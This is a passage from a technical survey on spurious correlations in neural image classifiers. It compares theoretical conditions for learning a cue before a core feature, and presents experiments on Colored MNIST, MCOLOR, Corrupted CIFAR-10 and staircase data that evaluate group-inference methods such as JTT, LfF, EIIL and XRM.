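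All the examples pull the core part in the same direction, so it grows at a rate of $\beta^c/2$. Aligned and conflicting examples pull the cue part in opposite directions, so it grows at a rate of $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)/2$. If 95% of the examples are aligned, for instance, 90% of the pull remains. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, the pulls cancel and the cue part doesn't grow at first, however strong the cue is.

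Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) derive a similar formula for a two-layer network in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Each input in their model is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a cue vector $v_s$ and noise. In the first steps of training, the core feature's contribution to the output grows with $\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ times the number of examples in the class. The cue's contribution grows with $\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ times the difference between the number of examples with the cue in that class and the number in the other class. The paper also introduces SPARE, which groups training examples by the network's early outputs.

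*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a convolutional network and images that each consist of a core patch, a cue patch and a noise patch. The network cubes its internal signals, so the condition for which feature it learns first depends on the cubes of the feature strengths.

The next table compares the three conditions for two balanced classes. The last two columns give the strength the cue needs, as a multiple of the core feature's strength.

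| Model | Cue leads if | At 95% correlation | At 60% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* | $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$ | 1.11 | 5.00 |
| Yang and colleagues | $\lVert v_s\rVert^2(2\alpha-1)>\lVert v_c\rVert^2$ | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| Deng and colleagues | $\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c^3$ | 1.04 | 1.71 |

The numbers differ because the papers define strength differently. The first two conditions are the same if $\beta$ stands for the squared length of the vector. In all three models, the cue has to be stronger than the core feature, and the required margin grows as the correlation weakens.

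A small lead can also grow quickly. In Deng and colleagues' network, the weight $x$ on a feature grows roughly as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta A x_t^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the feature's strength and, for the cue, on the correlation. Suppose both weights start at the same small value, with $A=1$ for the core feature and $A=0.9$ for the cue, as equal strengths would give at 95% correlation. If growth is treated as continuous, the cue's weight has increased only tenfold when the core feature's weight takes off. The random starting weights matter just as much. If the cue's weight happened to start 12% higher, the cue would take off first.

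### Conditions on noise

Signal strength sets the order in the first steps, but noise can change it later. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as $R=\sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, the size of the noise divided by the length of the feature's vector. Early in training their network behaves almost like a linear model. They show that once this linear stage converges, the core feature contributes at most about

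$$\sqrt2\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output on an aligned example, where the target output is 1 in size. If the cue's ratio $R_s$ is a twentieth of the core feature's ratio $R_c$, the core feature contributes at most 0.07 and the cue largely determines the output. The theorem also requires the conflicting share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover a fixed share of 5%.

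Strength and noise matter at different times, so which feature appears to be learned first can depend on when the network is examined. For example, the core vector might be twice as long as the cue vector but have 20 times its noise-to-signal ratio, with a cue that is right on nearly every example. The core feature then contributes about four times as much as the cue in the first steps, but at most 0.07 times as much by the end of the linear stage. An identification model would therefore mostly reflect the core feature if stopped after a few steps, and the cue if stopped later.

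Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, place the noise elsewhere. In their model the label equals a core signal plus noise of size $\eta_{\text{core}}$, and the cue equals the label plus noise of size $\eta_{\text{spu}}$. The training loss is lowest when the core feature receives a share

$$\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight and the cue receives the rest. If the core noise is half the cue noise, the core feature's share is 80%. If it is twice the cue noise, its share is 20%.

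Retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation tests how well the network's internal features work. The error can then come close to the best possible when core noise is low, but it can stay well above that level when core noise is high. These theorems don't show which feature the network learned first. Core noise affects how easy the core feature is to learn, but it also limits how well that feature predicts the label.

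Ye and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by flipping some of the labels. With no flips, standard training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.81 percentage points over the pretrained network it started from. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. It already lowered accuracy at 6%, just above the 5% of images on which the background misleads. JTT was more sensitive to the noise. As flips rose from zero to 10%, its worst-group accuracy after the same retraining fell from 93.3% to 78.6%, while that of standard training fell from 95.0% to 87.6%.

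### When the core feature is stronger

Most of these theorems give sufficient conditions for the cue to dominate. They don't prove that the network learns the core feature first when those conditions fail. For example, Yang and colleagues' bound of $\sqrt2 R_s/R_c$ reaches 1.41 when the two ratios are equal. The target output has magnitude 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Deng and colleagues argue from their growth rates that the network learns the core feature rapidly whenever $\beta_c>\beta_s$, even if the groups are unbalanced. However, their formal theorem assumes a core feature much weaker than the cue. Their two conditions also don't determine which feature the network learns first in some cases. At 95% correlation, this happens when the core feature has between 96.5% and 100% of the cue's strength. At 60% correlation, the range is 58% to 100%.

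A corollary in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows that the condition is both necessary and sufficient at initialization, so the core part grows faster when the inequality is reversed.

The growth rates also show what happens to each group. An example's margin is the network's output in favour of the recorded label, so a negative margin means an error. On aligned examples the two parts of the network work together, and on conflicting examples they oppose each other. The initial growth rates of the margin are therefore

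$$\tfrac12\big(\beta^c+\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\big(\beta^c-\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\big).$$

When solid colour has strength 3, shape has strength 1 and the correlation is 95%, aligned images initially move towards the right answer at a rate of 1.85, while conflicting images move away from it at a rate of 0.85. If a faint tint with strength 0.5 replaces the solid colour, both groups move towards the right answer, but conflicting images move more slowly, at a rate of 0.275 compared with 0.725 for aligned images.

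A core-first setting doesn't always make the groups equally difficult. Suppose one digit is so smudged that its shape contributes 0.15 to the growth rate instead of the usual 0.5. The tint contributes 0.225, so the network gets the smudged digit right if the colours align and wrong if they conflict. It gets a mislabelled digit wrong either way, because the shape contributes the full 0.5 against the recorded label. The error set would then contain the mislabelled images and the smudged conflicting ones, and its enrichment could be above 1. This example extends the published model by letting images differ in clarity. It suggests that enrichment is close to 1 only if the cue has almost no influence on the output or mislabelled images make up most of the errors.

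### How a learned cue slows the core feature

Even when a network starts learning the core feature slightly before the cue, it may learn the cue before it has finished learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculate how learning the cue affects the core feature's gradient.

A network that uses only the cue, and uses it as well as possible, gives the cue's answer with confidence $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.95$, it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on aligned examples and 0.05 on conflicting ones. The pull from each example is one minus this probability, which is 0.05 for an aligned example and 0.95 for a conflicting one. Averaged over the data, the pull towards the core feature is

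$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a spurious correlation, the average pull would be ½, so the learned cue scales the core feature's gradient by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. At 95% correlation this factor is 0.19, which leaves the core feature with about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. Half of the remaining pull comes from the conflicting examples, although they make up only 5% of the data. At 60% correlation the factor is 0.96, so a weakly correlated cue hardly slows the learning of the core feature, but at 99% it falls to 0.04 and learning nearly stops.

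The slowdown is smaller if the network has already learned part of the core feature. Suppose that part alone would give the right label 88% confidence. If the cue's contribution minimizes the loss at 95% correlation, Qiu and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 0.37 instead of 0.19. The network is then 98% confident in the right label on aligned examples and 56% on conflicting ones. It classifies both groups correctly, so JTT's error set would contain neither. But the loss on a conflicting example is about 25 times as large, so a method that uses loss size might still tell the groups apart.

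Learning the core feature also slows learning of the cue. If the core part gives every example's label a confidence of $p$, the cue's gradient falls to $2(1-p)$ times its initial size, which is 0.24 times at 88% confidence and 0.02 times at 99%. A core feature that determines the label exactly can therefore remove almost all of the cue's gradient, whereas a cue with 95% correlation leaves the core feature with 19% of its initial gradient.

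Wrong labels weaken this protection. If 10% of labels are wrong, and colour matches the recorded label equally often whether that label is right or wrong, a well-trained shape classifier predicts with only 90% confidence. The gradient for colour then levels off at 0.36 of its initial size instead of falling towards zero, so training keeps pushing the network to learn colour even after it has learned shape.

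### Where the models are too simple

The theorems describe networks much simpler than those in the experiments on Waterbirds or CelebA. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* analyzes networks in the infinite-width limit, where training behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The internal features of real networks change during training, which may make a feature easier or harder to extract. The theorem also guarantees its result only for an initial period of training, of unspecified length. A group-inference method may stop its first network after many passes through the data, so the guarantee may not cover it.

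All of these models also separate the core feature from the cue. The Boolean model assigns them different bits, and the vector models assign them perpendicular directions. But colour and shape in a photograph share the same pixels, and a convolutional network may use the same filters for both. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be fully separate.

Their analysis covers only parts of training. The slowdown result assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the cue while the rest has learned nothing. They leave a full analysis to future work and note that, even without a spurious cue, researchers have analysed training from start to finish only for parity functions of two bits. Parity functions also differ from the staircase functions on which the network learned both features at once, because learning only some of a parity function's bits does not improve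 the network's predictions.

A researcher can set the strengths $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ in an artificial dataset, but they are hard to measure in a collection of photographs. Using the formulas also requires knowing which feature is core, and the training data alone isn't enough to determine that.

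## Experiments that swap the label and the cue

The strength of a feature is hard to measure in real images, but researchers can compare two features without measuring either one. They train a network to predict one feature while the other serves as the spurious cue, then swap the roles. If the cue harms performance in only one of the two arrangements, the most likely reason is that one feature is easier for the network to learn.

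### The same images with the roles exchanged

Nam and colleagues swapped the label and the cue in coloured digits and in Corrupted CIFAR-10. In their Colored MNIST, a network can learn to classify the digit with colour as the cue, or the colour with the digit as the cue. They made two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, one with effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the other with several kinds of noise and blur.

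For each arrangement, they trained one network on data with the spurious correlation and another on data without it. They tested both on balanced data, in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The correlation strength appears to be 99%, because their results for that strength include the same score of 50.34% for digits.

| Images | Label | Cue | Accuracy after training with the correlation | Accuracy after training without it |
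|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (snow, fog and others) | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (snow, fog and others) | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (noise and blur) | Corruption | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (noise and blur) | Object | Corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |

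The correlation lowered the digit classifier's accuracy by 46 percentage points and the colour classifier's by 0.03. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it lowered the object classifiers' accuracy by 57 to 59 points and the corruption classifiers' by little more than one.

Swapping the label and the cue does not change two factors often used to explain the damage. Each digit has its own colour, so the cue agrees with the label on 99% of the images whether the label is the digit or the colour. In principle, the core feature also fully determines the label either way. The difference in damage must therefore come from the features themselves.

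The experiment still leaves some doubt about what "easier" means, because it can't distinguish a core feature that the network learns slowly from one that it never learns to recognize very well. Even when trained without a spurious correlation, the digit classifier got only 96.41% of new images right. Colour agrees with the digit on 99% of images like those in the training set, so colour was the more reliable guide for this network. The gap is wider for objects, where training without the correlation gave about 80% accuracy.

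### Malignant and benign cues

Nam and colleagues call a spurious cue malignant if training on data with the correlation lowers accuracy on balanced test data, compared with training on data without it, and benign otherwise. These definitions depend only on the outcome. Nam and colleagues attribute the outcome to ease of learning but did not measure ease separately in this experiment.

Under a literal reading of the definition, the objects in Corrupted CIFAR-10 are slightly malignant, because the error rate on corruptions rose from 0.38% to 1.66% in one version and from 0.20% to 1.36% in the other. In practice, "benign" has to mean that the damage is very small, and how small is a matter of judgement.

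The same cue can also be benign in one dataset and malignant in another. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) trained digit classifiers at different correlation strengths and checked whether their predictions followed the digit or the colour. At lower strengths, the predictions matched the digit on nearly all training images and matched the colour only as often as the digit and colour agreed, so the colour was benign. At higher strengths, the colour became malignant. The paper concludes that a malignant cue must be easier to learn than the label and correlate strongly enough with it. This agrees with the theory, in which a strong cue leads only if the correlation is high enough to preserve its advantage.

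### What the losses look like

The two kinds of cue also produce different losses during training. With a malignant cue, Nam and colleagues found that the loss on aligned images quickly fell towards zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first, and began to fall only when the loss on aligned images was near zero. Simple models of a cue-first setting predict this initial rise.

Under a benign cue, the loss curves for aligned and conflicting images were almost indistinguishable. They were closer than the theory requires. In the faint-tint example, the network learned shape first, but conflicting images still moved towards the right answer at less than half the speed of aligned ones. This closeness suggests that digit shape had very little influence on the colour classifier at any stage.

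A method that uses losses to find conflicting images would fail here. If the losses are the same in both groups, the error rates will probably be similar, so enrichment should be close to 1. However, Nam and colleagues plotted only the average loss of each group and did not report error sets for the benign pairs.

They didn't run LfF on the benign pairs either. Every LfF result on these datasets uses the digit or the object as the label, and the paper's other tests also use cues they expected to be harmful. No one appears to have published later results for LfF or JTT on the same benign pairs. The nearest tests use other versions of the coloured digits.

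### One dataset with two possible core features

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) went further than exchanging the labels. They built two tasks whose training data, including the labels, have the same distribution. The tasks differ only in which feature the label is meant to depend on.

One task is the two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels do not match the digit's shape. The other is a variant called MCOLOR. In both, the training data consist of the following kinds of image.

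| Features that agree with the label | Share of training images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape therefore agrees with the label on 75% of the images and colour on 85%. Two different processes can produce these proportions.

1. In Colored MNIST, shape comes first. The label matches the shape with probability 0.75, and the colour then matches the label with a probability that varies between two environments, 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other.
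2. In MCOLOR, colour comes first. The label matches the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

Someone who knows which environment each image came from can tell these processes apart, because only the core feature agrees with the label equally often in every environment.

| Dataset | Shape agrees, environment 1 | Shape agrees, environment 2 | Colour agrees, environment 1 | Colour agrees, environment 2 |
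|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| MCOLOR | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

If the two environments are equally large and someone mixes them without keeping a record, both datasets have the proportions in the earlier table. The inputs and labels then don't show whether the label was meant to depend on shape or colour.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to other data. For any joint distribution of the core feature $X_v$, the cue $X_s$ and the label $Y$, it constructs another process that produces the same distribution but has a different core feature. With a single core feature, the construction has three steps.

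1. Draw the old cue $X_s$ and treat it as the new core feature.
2. Draw the label from its distribution given the cue, using random noise to supply whatever the cue leaves undecided.
3. Draw the old core feature $X_v$ from its distribution given both the label and the cue.

The result has the right distribution because

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any ordering of the variables. When there are several core features, the proof uses one of them as the cue and leaves the rest unchanged.

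The theorem is consistent with one process being more believable than the other. Anyone who knows what handwritten digits are for will guess that shape matters, and will usually be right, but this knowledge comes from outside the training data.

The order in which a network learns two features therefore can't show which one was intended. A network trained in the same way on mixed data with the same distribution should tend to learn colour first in both tasks, which makes Colored MNIST a cue-first setting and MCOLOR a core-first one. To resolve this ambiguity, JTT and LfF rely on the assumption that the feature learned later is the intended one. Lin and colleagues would instead add information such as the time or place at which each example was recorded.

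### Results on MCOLOR

In both datasets' test sets, the cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues compared standard training, LfF and EIIL with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is given the true environments. Their oracle is a network trained on the core feature alone. The last two rows show what a perfect colour classifier and a perfect shape classifier would score, calculated from the proportions above.

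| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Oracle | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |

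Each method that does not receive environments has nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected when the training data have the same distribution. On both datasets, standard training produced something close to a colour classifier and EIIL produced something close to a shape classifier. EIIL scored 53 points higher than standard training on one test set and 62 points lower on the other because a different feature predicts the label in each test set. Only IRM used a different feature on each dataset, and it had been given the environment of each image.

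EIIL fails on MCOLOR because of how it splits the images into environments. Its reference model relies mostly on colour, so EIIL splits the images by whether colour agrees with the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so an invariant learner should treat shape as the core feature, which is correct on Colored MNIST but wrong on MCOLOR.

The LfF result is harder to interpret. A network that had switched to shape would do far worse on the MCOLOR test set than on the training set, but LfF lost most of its accuracy on both, and the two accuracies are only 2.4 points apart. One possible reason is that LfF gave extra weight to the 15% of images whose colour doesn't match the label, which would make colour harder to learn without making shape the obvious alternative. LfF also did badly on Colored MNIST, where its assumption about learning order ought to hold, so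 the reversed roles can't fully explain its poor result on MCOLOR.

Lin and colleagues did not test JTT, but the proportions show the danger. Suppose the identification model uses only colour. Its error set is then the 15% of images whose colour contradicts the label. If each of these counts twice in the second stage, colour agrees with the label on

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+2\times0.15}=74\%$$

of the weighted data, which is already below the 75% for shape. At $\lambda=6$, the smallest value that Liu and colleagues chose for their datasets, the figure is 49%. The second network would then have good reason to rely on shape, the spurious cue.

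Standard training wasn't perfect on MCOLOR either, scoring 80.1% on the test set, almost five points below the oracle. Colour and shape point to different labels on 32.5% of the training images, and colour is right in about 65% of those cases. The best rule is therefore to follow colour every time, which gives 85% accuracy. The network reached 86.3% on the training set, higher than any rule based on colour and shape can score, so it must have memorized some labels.

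On the MCOLOR test set, the two features disagree on 78% of the images, so even occasional use of shape noticeably lowers accuracy. If the network follows shape in a fraction $f$ of the disagreements, its test accuracy is $0.85-0.75f$. An accuracy of 80.1% corresponds to an $f$ of about 6.5%. The equivalent calculation for Colored MNIST gives 6.9%. These rough estimates ignore other kinds of error, but their close match supports the view that standard training produced almost the same classifier on both datasets.

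### Easier or merely more predictive

Colour in MCOLOR is easier to learn than shape, and it also agrees with the label more often. A network would rely on colour whether it was biased towards easy features or towards predictive ones, so MCOLOR can't show which property caused the inference methods to fail.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that predictiveness alone can be enough. They generated examples with one core number and one cue number, each drawn from a bell curve of the same width centred on +1 or −1, so neither number is obviously easier to extract. They varied how often each number agreed with the label. The accuracies below are for the worst of four test environments.

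| Core feature agrees with label | Cue agrees with label, on average | Standard training, worst case | EIIL, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |

EIIL did better than standard training whenever the cue was clearly more predictive than the core feature. It did 40 points worse in the one case where the core feature was clearly more predictive. When the two were about equally predictive, EIIL had a slightly better worst case but a lower average (50.8% against 68.7%).

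Creager and colleagues' label-noise experiment on Colored MNIST supported the same conclusion, as did a test in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023). The test kept the agreement between shape and label at 80% and lowered the agreement between colour and label from 90% to 70%. Standard training improved as colour became less predictive, while EIIL failed because its reference model no longer relied on colour alone.

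To separate the two explanations, researchers also need a test in which the core feature is easy to learn but less predictive than the cue. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) included such a case among four versions of the coloured digits. The paper introduces XRM, a group-inference method that trains two networks on separate halves of the data. When one network confidently predicts a different label for an image it has not trained on, XRM often replaces the image's label with that prediction. This makes both networks rely more heavily on whatever they learn first. XRM then uses their mistakes to form groups for group DRO.

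| Core feature | Core feature agrees with label | Cue agrees with label | Standard training | XRM with group DRO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM came close to the oracle when shape was the core feature but fell well below standard training when colour was the core feature. This held whether the core feature was more or less predictive than the cue. In the third row, standard training matched the oracle even though shape was the more predictive feature, which suggests that the network preferred colour because it was easier to learn.

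The second and third rows of the table have the same training distribution, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. A classifier that scored 75% in the third row by following colour would score only about 10% in the second, yet standard training scored 67% there. The runs must therefore have differed in something besides the training distribution, perhaps the chosen settings or the length of training. The comparison between XRM and standard training within each row is still informative, but the table is weak evidence about how ease of learning and predictiveness each affect which feature a network uses.

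### Whether a core-first setting does any harm

All of this may matter little in practice, because standard training already works when a network learns the core feature first, so nobody needs a method for guessing groups. Nam and colleagues' results on benign pairs are consistent with this. Standard training lost at most 1.3 points to the spurious correlation, and the colour classifier had almost no errors left to correct.

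The objection fails on MCOLOR for two reasons. Standard training scored 4.9 points below the oracle, so a better method could have improved on it. The inference methods also did worse than standard training, LfF by 5.9 points and EIIL by 62.3. The gap between standard training and the oracle is the less certain finding, because Pezeshki and colleagues' version of standard training matched the oracle on what should be the same data. But in their results, too, a group-inference method did much worse than standard training when colour was the core feature.

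The benign pairs and MCOLOR probably differ because more errors remain in MCOLOR after the network has learned the core feature. When the label is the colour, a colour classifier is right on nearly every image, so JTT has few images to give extra weight to. In MCOLOR, the colour is wrong on 15% of the training images, and JTT gives those images extra weight.

Factors other than wrong labels can also cause trouble. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran LfF on coloured digits and corrupted photographs with no spurious correlation. This is the limiting case of a core-first setting, since the network has nothing to learn from the cue.

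| Method | Colored MNIST without the correlation | Corrupted CIFAR-10 without the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| LfF | 70.2% | 52.0% |
| LfF with disrupted images for the biased network | 93.2% | 57.3% |

LfF lost 24 points on the digits and 16 on the photographs. Kuang and colleagues argue that its biased network learns the core feature and has a small loss on most images, so those images get little weight when the final network trains. The final network then learns too little from these good examples.

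The last row of the table shows a test of this explanation. Kuang and colleagues cut each image into patches and shuffled them before giving it to the biased network, which destroyed most of the shape but left the colour. The biased network could then learn little about digits, and LfF recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on Colored MNIST. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it recovered only about a third, possibly because shuffling leaves some information about the object.

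A poor result from LfF doesn't by itself prove that a network learned the core feature first. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) found that LfF could also do worse than standard training on versions of CelebA with 1% and 5% conflicting examples. Its results there varied widely between runs, which the paper attributes to sensitivity to the training settings.

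Users would reject a method that does worse than standard training if their validation set showed the damage. In MCOLOR, a few hundred images in which shape no longer correlates with the label would be enough to reject EIIL. But on a validation set drawn from the same mixture as the training data, EIIL would look only moderately worse, with an accuracy of about 74% compared with about 85% for a colour classifier. Users of these methods expect to trade some average accuracy for robustness, so they could easily accept that loss. They would see almost the same drop on ordinary Colored MNIST, where they would be right to accept it.

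XRM does not use group labels, even to choose its settings. It keeps the pair of networks that replaced the most labels, on the assumption that each replacement signals reliance on a spurious cue. When colour is the core feature, many of the replaced labels will belong to images whose colour contradicts the label. The rule would then favour the networks that follow the core feature most closely and would count their disagreement with noisy labels as evidence of bias.

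## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the cue

Swapping the label and the cue compares two extremes, with colour either far easier or far harder for the network to learn than the digit. Several papers instead change the cue's difficulty in steps. A full range of steps would show how hard the cue must be before early errors no longer identify the conflicting examples, but most of these experiments stop before the cue becomes harder than the core feature.

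### Staircase functions

Qiu and colleagues control difficulty most directly, because they can set the degree of each Boolean feature. A staircase function of degree $d$ adds up products of the first bits and takes the sign:

$$\mathrm{sc}_d(x)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\ge 0\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With three bits, the string (+1, −1, −1) gives the terms +1, −1 and +1, so the label is +1. A network that uses only the first bit is right on 75% of three-bit strings. If it also learns the product of the first two bits, these two terms determine the label whenever they agree, which is half the time. Each term the network learns lowers the loss and helps it learn the next one. The computation needed therefore grows only polynomially with the degree.

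Qiu and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new strings. They counted the epochs until its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. Easier cues generally caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to about 80%, after which the delay grew quickly. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When the training set was limited, the cues lowered final accuracy instead of only delaying learning.

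Each term in a staircase behaves like an independent coin flip, and the label is the majority of the flips, so we can calculate how well the first bit of each feature predicts the label before the network has learned anything else. The table assumes a correlation strength of 90%.

| Cue degree | Core degree | First cue bit matches the label | First core bit matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 62.5% | 60.5% |
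| 10 | 14 | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| 14 | 7 | 58.4% | 65.6% |

Qiu and colleagues used cues of degree 7 and 10 with a core feature of degree 14. By this measure, the easier cue starts only two percentage points ahead of the core feature, and the harder one starts slightly behind it. The calculation isn't in their paper and covers only the first step of learning, so it doesn't show which complete feature the network learns first. But it helps explain why the network learns both staircases at once.

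A cue of degree 14 with a core feature of degree 7 would be a much clearer core-first setting. Qiu and colleagues define the cue as the simpler of the two features, so their framework excludes this case.

### Domino images

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar series on pictures. A domino image joins two unrelated pictures, one of which determines the label while the other serves as the cue. In the first series, the core feature was whether a photograph showed a truck or a car. The cue was one of three pairs, which Qiu and colleagues list in ascending order of difficulty:

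- a handwritten 0 or 1
- a handwritten 7 or 9
- a dress or a coat, from a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing.

The correlation strength stayed at 95%. Harder cues had less influence on the network's final performance, as they did in the staircase data. This test isolates the cue's effect less well than the Boolean one, because there were only 10,000 photographs of trucks and cars and the network never learned to tell them apart perfectly. Some of its errors come from the difficulty of the core feature rather than from the cue.

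Qiu and colleagues also compared randomly initialized networks with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pretrained networks were more robust to the cue at every level of difficulty and relied on it less throughout training. Pretraining on photographs probably makes trucks and cars easier to recognize before the experiment begins. The same dataset could therefore be cue-first for a randomly initialized network but closer to the boundary for a pretrained one.

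### Scoring a guess about the groups

To test group inference, Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after every epoch and compared the examples that each method picked out with the true conflicting examples. Besides the Jaccard score, they used containment, which is the conflicting share of the inferred set. For JTT, dividing it by the conflicting share of the training data gives the enrichment of the error set. The Jaccard score also penalizes a method for the conflicting examples that it misses. If recall is the share of conflicting examples that the method finds, then

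$$\frac{1}{\text{Jaccard}}=\frac{1}{\text{containment}}+\frac{1}{\text{recall}}-1.$$

The next table shows how the scores behave for 1,000 examples, of which 100 are conflicting.

| Errors of the first network | Jaccard | Containment | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 conflicting examples and nothing else | 1.00 | 100% | 10 |
| 50 conflicting examples and nothing else | 0.50 | 100% | 10 |
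| All 100 conflicting examples and 100 aligned ones | 0.50 | 50% | 5 |
| 10% of each group | 0.05 | 10% | 1 |

A Jaccard score of 0.5 can therefore come from an error set that JTT could use well. If the set contains half of the conflicting examples and no aligned ones, giving those examples a high weight may be enough to break the correlation. A core-first setting would give a score near 0.05 here if the network misclassified both groups at the same rate.

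### Hard Staircase and Hard Domino

Qiu and colleagues built two datasets with more difficult cues.

| Dataset | Core feature | Cue | Correlation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Staircase | Staircase of degree 14 | Staircase of degree 10 | 90% |
| Hard Domino | Cat or dog | Truck or car | 95% |

Hard Staircase has 60,000 training strings, so about 6,000 are conflicting. In Hard Domino, the cue is the truck or car that was the core feature in the easier series.

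The best Jaccard scores of JTT and SPARE stayed below 0.5 on both Hard Domino and the staircase data. After upsampling, the second network's worst-group accuracy was 42% on Hard Staircase and 53% on Hard Domino, no better than the first network's. Guessing gives 50% on a two-class task, so the second network was little or no better than guessing on the worst group.

These figures come from the stopping point with the best group inference, which someone without group labels could not identify. A stopping point chosen without those labels could give worse results.

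The network could learn the core features. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, its correlation with the core feature reached 0.62 on Hard Staircase (81% balanced accuracy) and 0.55 on Hard Domino (about 78%). Training from scratch without the spurious correlation gave balanced accuracies of 88% and 85%. For the original network and the debiasing methods, the correlation with the core feature ranged from −0.31 to 0.56 on Hard Staircase and from −0.22 to 0.375 on Hard Domino. A negative value means the network was wrong more often than right on balanced data.

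The early losses may still have contained useful information. Qiu and colleagues also tested methods that rank examples by loss, or by the disagreement between two networks, and select the top-ranked ones. Conflicting examples tended to rank highly. However, Qiu and colleagues set the number of selected examples to the true number of conflicting ones, which is hard to choose without knowing the cue.

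In both datasets, the cues are close to the core features in difficulty, and Qiu and colleagues don't show that either cue is harder, so neither dataset is a clear core-first setting. Group inference already fails in these borderline cases, but this doesn't establish what JTT does when the core feature is clearly easier.

In the paper's parity dataset, the cue is probably much easier to learn than the core feature, so the good inference scores on that dataset aren't evidence about settings where the core feature is easier to learn. The main text describes the cue as much the easier feature, and gives the cue degree 4 and the core feature degree 10. One figure caption swaps these degrees, which would make the core feature easier, but the caption is probably a mistake.

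### Fainter colours and milder corruptions

Nam and colleagues varied the cue in the data they used to test LfF. In Colored MNIST, they changed how far each image's colour randomly varied from the standard colour for its digit. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, they changed the severity of the corruption. They numbered the levels of cue "difficulty" from 1 to 4, but a higher number means the cue is easier to read. Level 4 gives the same results as their main experiments with a correlation strength of 99%.

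The table shows accuracy on balanced test data. "Weather and others" is the version with effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression.

| Clarity of the cue | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, LfF | Weather and others, standard | Weather and others, LfF | Noise and blur, standard | Noise and blur, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least clear) | 51.0% | 75.9% | 35.4% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 46.9% |
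| 2 | 50.9% | 74.1% | 29.3% | 47.2% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 72.5% | 26.4% | 44.1% | 22.1% | 41.5% |
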